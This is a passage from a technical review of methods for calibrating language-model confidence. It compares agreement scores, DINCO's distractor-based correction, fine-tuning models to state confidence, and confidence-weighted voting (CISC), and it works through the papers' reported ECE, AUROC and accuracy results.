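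Avg-Conf had a higher AUROC than agreement on five of the six sets, yet both average 0.669 because Avg-Conf did worse than guessing on school maths. Xiong and colleagues recommend the top-K prompt with repeated sampling and either Avg-Conf or Pair-Rank as a stable choice, but the school maths result makes Avg-Conf hard to call stable. (They also print an average ECE of 0.148 for Avg-Conf, while the six values average 0.115.)

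The published Avg-Conf formula may differ from the one used in the experiments. The paper describes the ordinary top-K score as Avg-Conf with a single reply, but the formula always gives 1 for a single reply. Pair-Rank raises a similar question. If every reply ranks both "yes" and "no", the best-fitting probability for "yes" is the share of replies that put it first, which is the agreement. The large drop in ECE on StrategyQA must therefore come from something else. The cause may be the fitting procedure, which can stop before it reaches 1 for unanimous answers and so produce more cautious scores.

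### Asking about the alternatives

The weighted average does not correct an inflated stated confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, correct it before combining it with agreement. They suspect that a model that knows little about a topic tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. For example, it might give 60% confidence to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that the same actor was born in 1990.

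Their method, DINCO, has the model generate alternative answers (distractors) and asks for its confidence in each one separately. Asking separately matters, because a model that sees all the options together can make its numbers add up to 1 by simple arithmetic. As in the earlier yes/no example, DINCO then divides the original confidence by the total if that exceeds 1. It averages the result equally with agreement:

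$$\text{DINCO} = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{Agreement} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_j w_j c_j\right)}$$

Here $c_0$ is the confidence in the original answer and $c_j$ is the confidence in distractor j. The weight $w_j$ comes from a small language model that checks whether claims imply or contradict each other. The weight shrinks when a distractor repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original answer. If the confidence is 60% for each of 1980, 1985 and 1990, the total is 1.8 and the corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.33. If two of five runs produced 1980, agreement is 0.4 and the final score is 0.37.

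Wang and Stengel-Eskin found evidence that the two parts differ. They compared the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate with the one it rated most likely to be true, and the two matched on only 592 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

The next table compares DINCO, which used five runs and five distractors, with agreement over ten runs. The standard version of DINCO uses token probabilities to measure the model's confidence, and the text-only version has the model state its confidence as a number.

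| Score | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Confidence-weighted agreement | 0.299 | 0.704 | 0.223 | 0.761 | 0.186 | 0.755 |
| DINCO, token probabilities | **0.097** | **0.879** | **0.089** | **0.786** | 0.088 | **0.762** |
| DINCO, text only | – | – | 0.161 | 0.605 | **0.079** | 0.697 |

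With token probabilities, DINCO beats agreement on both measures in all three tests. On TriviaQA, even agreement across 100 runs didn't match it, although DINCO used only 32% more computation than ten runs. When the model returns only text, the text-only version of DINCO improves calibration but ranks answers worse than agreement does.

GPT-4.1's text-only result shows that an equal average can fail. The corrected stated confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.607 and agreement over ten runs had 0.750, but their average had only 0.605. A weak score can dominate an equal average if its values vary more widely than those of the better score. So the finding that weights hardly matter for three reasoning models shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Meyer and colleagues also found no gain from combining the two scores in a small trivia test.

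Confidence-weighted agreement, which follows the same idea as Avg-Conf, ranked answers less well than plain agreement did for all four small open models in the main TriviaQA comparison. It did slightly better for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. The losses may occur because dissenting runs with very low confidence add almost nothing to the total, so an answer can score close to 1 even when the runs disagree.

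### Training the model to state its agreement

Every combined score so far needs several runs for each new question. Fine-tuning can move those runs to the training stage. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each training question and measured how much they agreed. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to give its most common answer with that accuracy as its confidence. The fine-tuned model needs only one run to give an answer and a confidence.

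Across three test sets from the training domains, this raised GPT-4.1 mini's average AUROC by 0.17 and lowered its ECE by 0.57, with no reliable change in accuracy. On GSM8K, the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and the ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.75 is right at most a quarter of the time, so GPT-4.1 mini probably answered these problems without working them out. The gain may be smaller for a model that reasons first.

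The improvement carried over only partly to medical and legal questions. Training a model to give a numerical confidence score didn't reliably make it better at picking which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training it to pick didn't reliably improve its scores. Training on both tasks together brought broader gains.

The choice of training examples can ruin the method. Cacioli tried it on Gemma 3 4B, using the share of correct samples as the target instead of agreement. The original, preregistered plan kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high and the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. The AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

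Cacioli then added the questions the model got wrong to the training data, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled confidence values stayed at 0.501, so the values mattered. But the trained model's stated confidence was now almost always either 5% or 95%. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated at 95% and 22% of those it rated at 5%. Its overall accuracy fell from 57.2% before training to 49.7%. Training only on right answers, as originally planned, had already lowered accuracy to 49.6%, so the added wrong answers don't explain the drop. This second attempt was not part of the registered plan, so it needs replication.

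An approach that needs less compute leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate predictor. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) samples as few as two answers per training question and records only whether they match. One comparison gives little information about how often the model would repeat its answer to that question, but many comparisons across similar questions reveal the average rate. The predictor learns to estimate this rate from the model's internal state or token probabilities, or from another model's processing of the text, and then needs only one answer per new question.

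Zollo and colleagues report much better calibration across nine reasoning models and five tasks, without using an answer key. But their mathematical guarantee applies to the agreement rate, not correctness, so even a perfect predictor of that rate would assign full confidence to a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

### Choosing an answer instead of scoring it

Stated confidence can also help decide which answer to return. Suppose three of five runs on the question about Henry's bike trip answer 40 miles with a confidence of 60 each, and two answer 25 miles with a confidence of 95 each. A plain vote picks 40. If each vote is weighted by its confidence, 25 wins by 190 to 180.

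Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, call this approach CISC. They give the run with confidence $c_i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

and return the answer with the highest total weight. The setting T, separate from the sampling temperature, controls how much confidence counts. A very large T gives a plain vote, and a very small one returns the answer from the most confident run.

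A confidence score that works well for flagging answers can be useless for weighting votes. For example, a model might get easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and always state those figures as its confidence. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated and would separate easy questions from hard ones. But every answer to the same question would have the same confidence, so weighting the votes wouldn't change which answer wins. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measured how often a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question, where guessing would score 50%.

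The table gives averages for nine instruction-tuned models on four test sets. Accuracy gains are relative to a plain vote with the same number of runs.

| Confidence used as weight | Right answer rated higher | Accuracy gain, 5 runs | Accuracy gain, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Stated from 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Probability of the whole reply | 59.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
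| Probability of replying "1" | **62.3%** | **1.6%** | **1.1%** |

In the best method, the model rates its answer as 0 or 1, and the token probability of "1" is used as the confidence score. With ten runs, this method matched a plain vote with 18.6 runs on average. Stated confidence from 0 to 100, which needs only the model's text output, matched a plain vote with 14.4 runs. The accuracy gains were only about 1%, but plain voting improves so slowly that it needs many more runs to gain that much.

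Much of the gain came from settling tied votes. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used the best method only to break ties, accuracy still rose by 1.3% with five runs and 0.7% with ten.

The method also needs a suitable T, chosen here using a tenth of the data. With T set to 1 and stated confidence as the weight, accuracy with ten runs fell by 1.4%. If confidence stays on a scale from 0 to 100, setting T to 1 gives a run with confidence 95 about 150 times the weight of a run with confidence 90, so one overconfident run can outvote all the others.

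Althoubi reached a more negative conclusion after testing seven ways of weighting the votes on eight models and five test sets. None of the 280 comparisons with a plain vote over eight runs showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

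The two results conflict less than they seem, because Althoubi's individual tests could hardly have detected gains as small as CISC's. Each test set had between 83 and 500 problems. With 280 tests, the strictest threshold is a p-value of about 0.0002. To meet it, a weighted vote would have to correct at least 13 of the plain vote's mistakes without adding any. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models got 15 to 18 of the 500 MATH-500 problems wrong after a plain vote, so a weighted vote would have had to fix most of them.

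Taubenfeld and colleagues had far more data, about 150,000 pooled results, and found narrow intervals that excluded zero for every method. But those results come from nine models answering the same roughly 17,000 questions, so they are not fully independent and the true intervals are probably wider.

The methods and models differed too. Althoubi lists signals such as token probabilities, reply length and counts of hedging words, but no stated percentage. Half of the eight models were reasoning models, so voting had fewer mistakes to correct. There was still a small average improvement of 0.15 percentage points on the largest test set. The most likely explanation for both studies' results is that confidence weights improve voting a little, and help least when the model is already accurate.

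Weighted voting favours answers with high stated confidence, so the wrong answers it returns will tend to have higher stated confidence than those from a plain vote. Anyone who switches to it should choose a new threshold for flagging answers, using the answers that the weighted vote returns.
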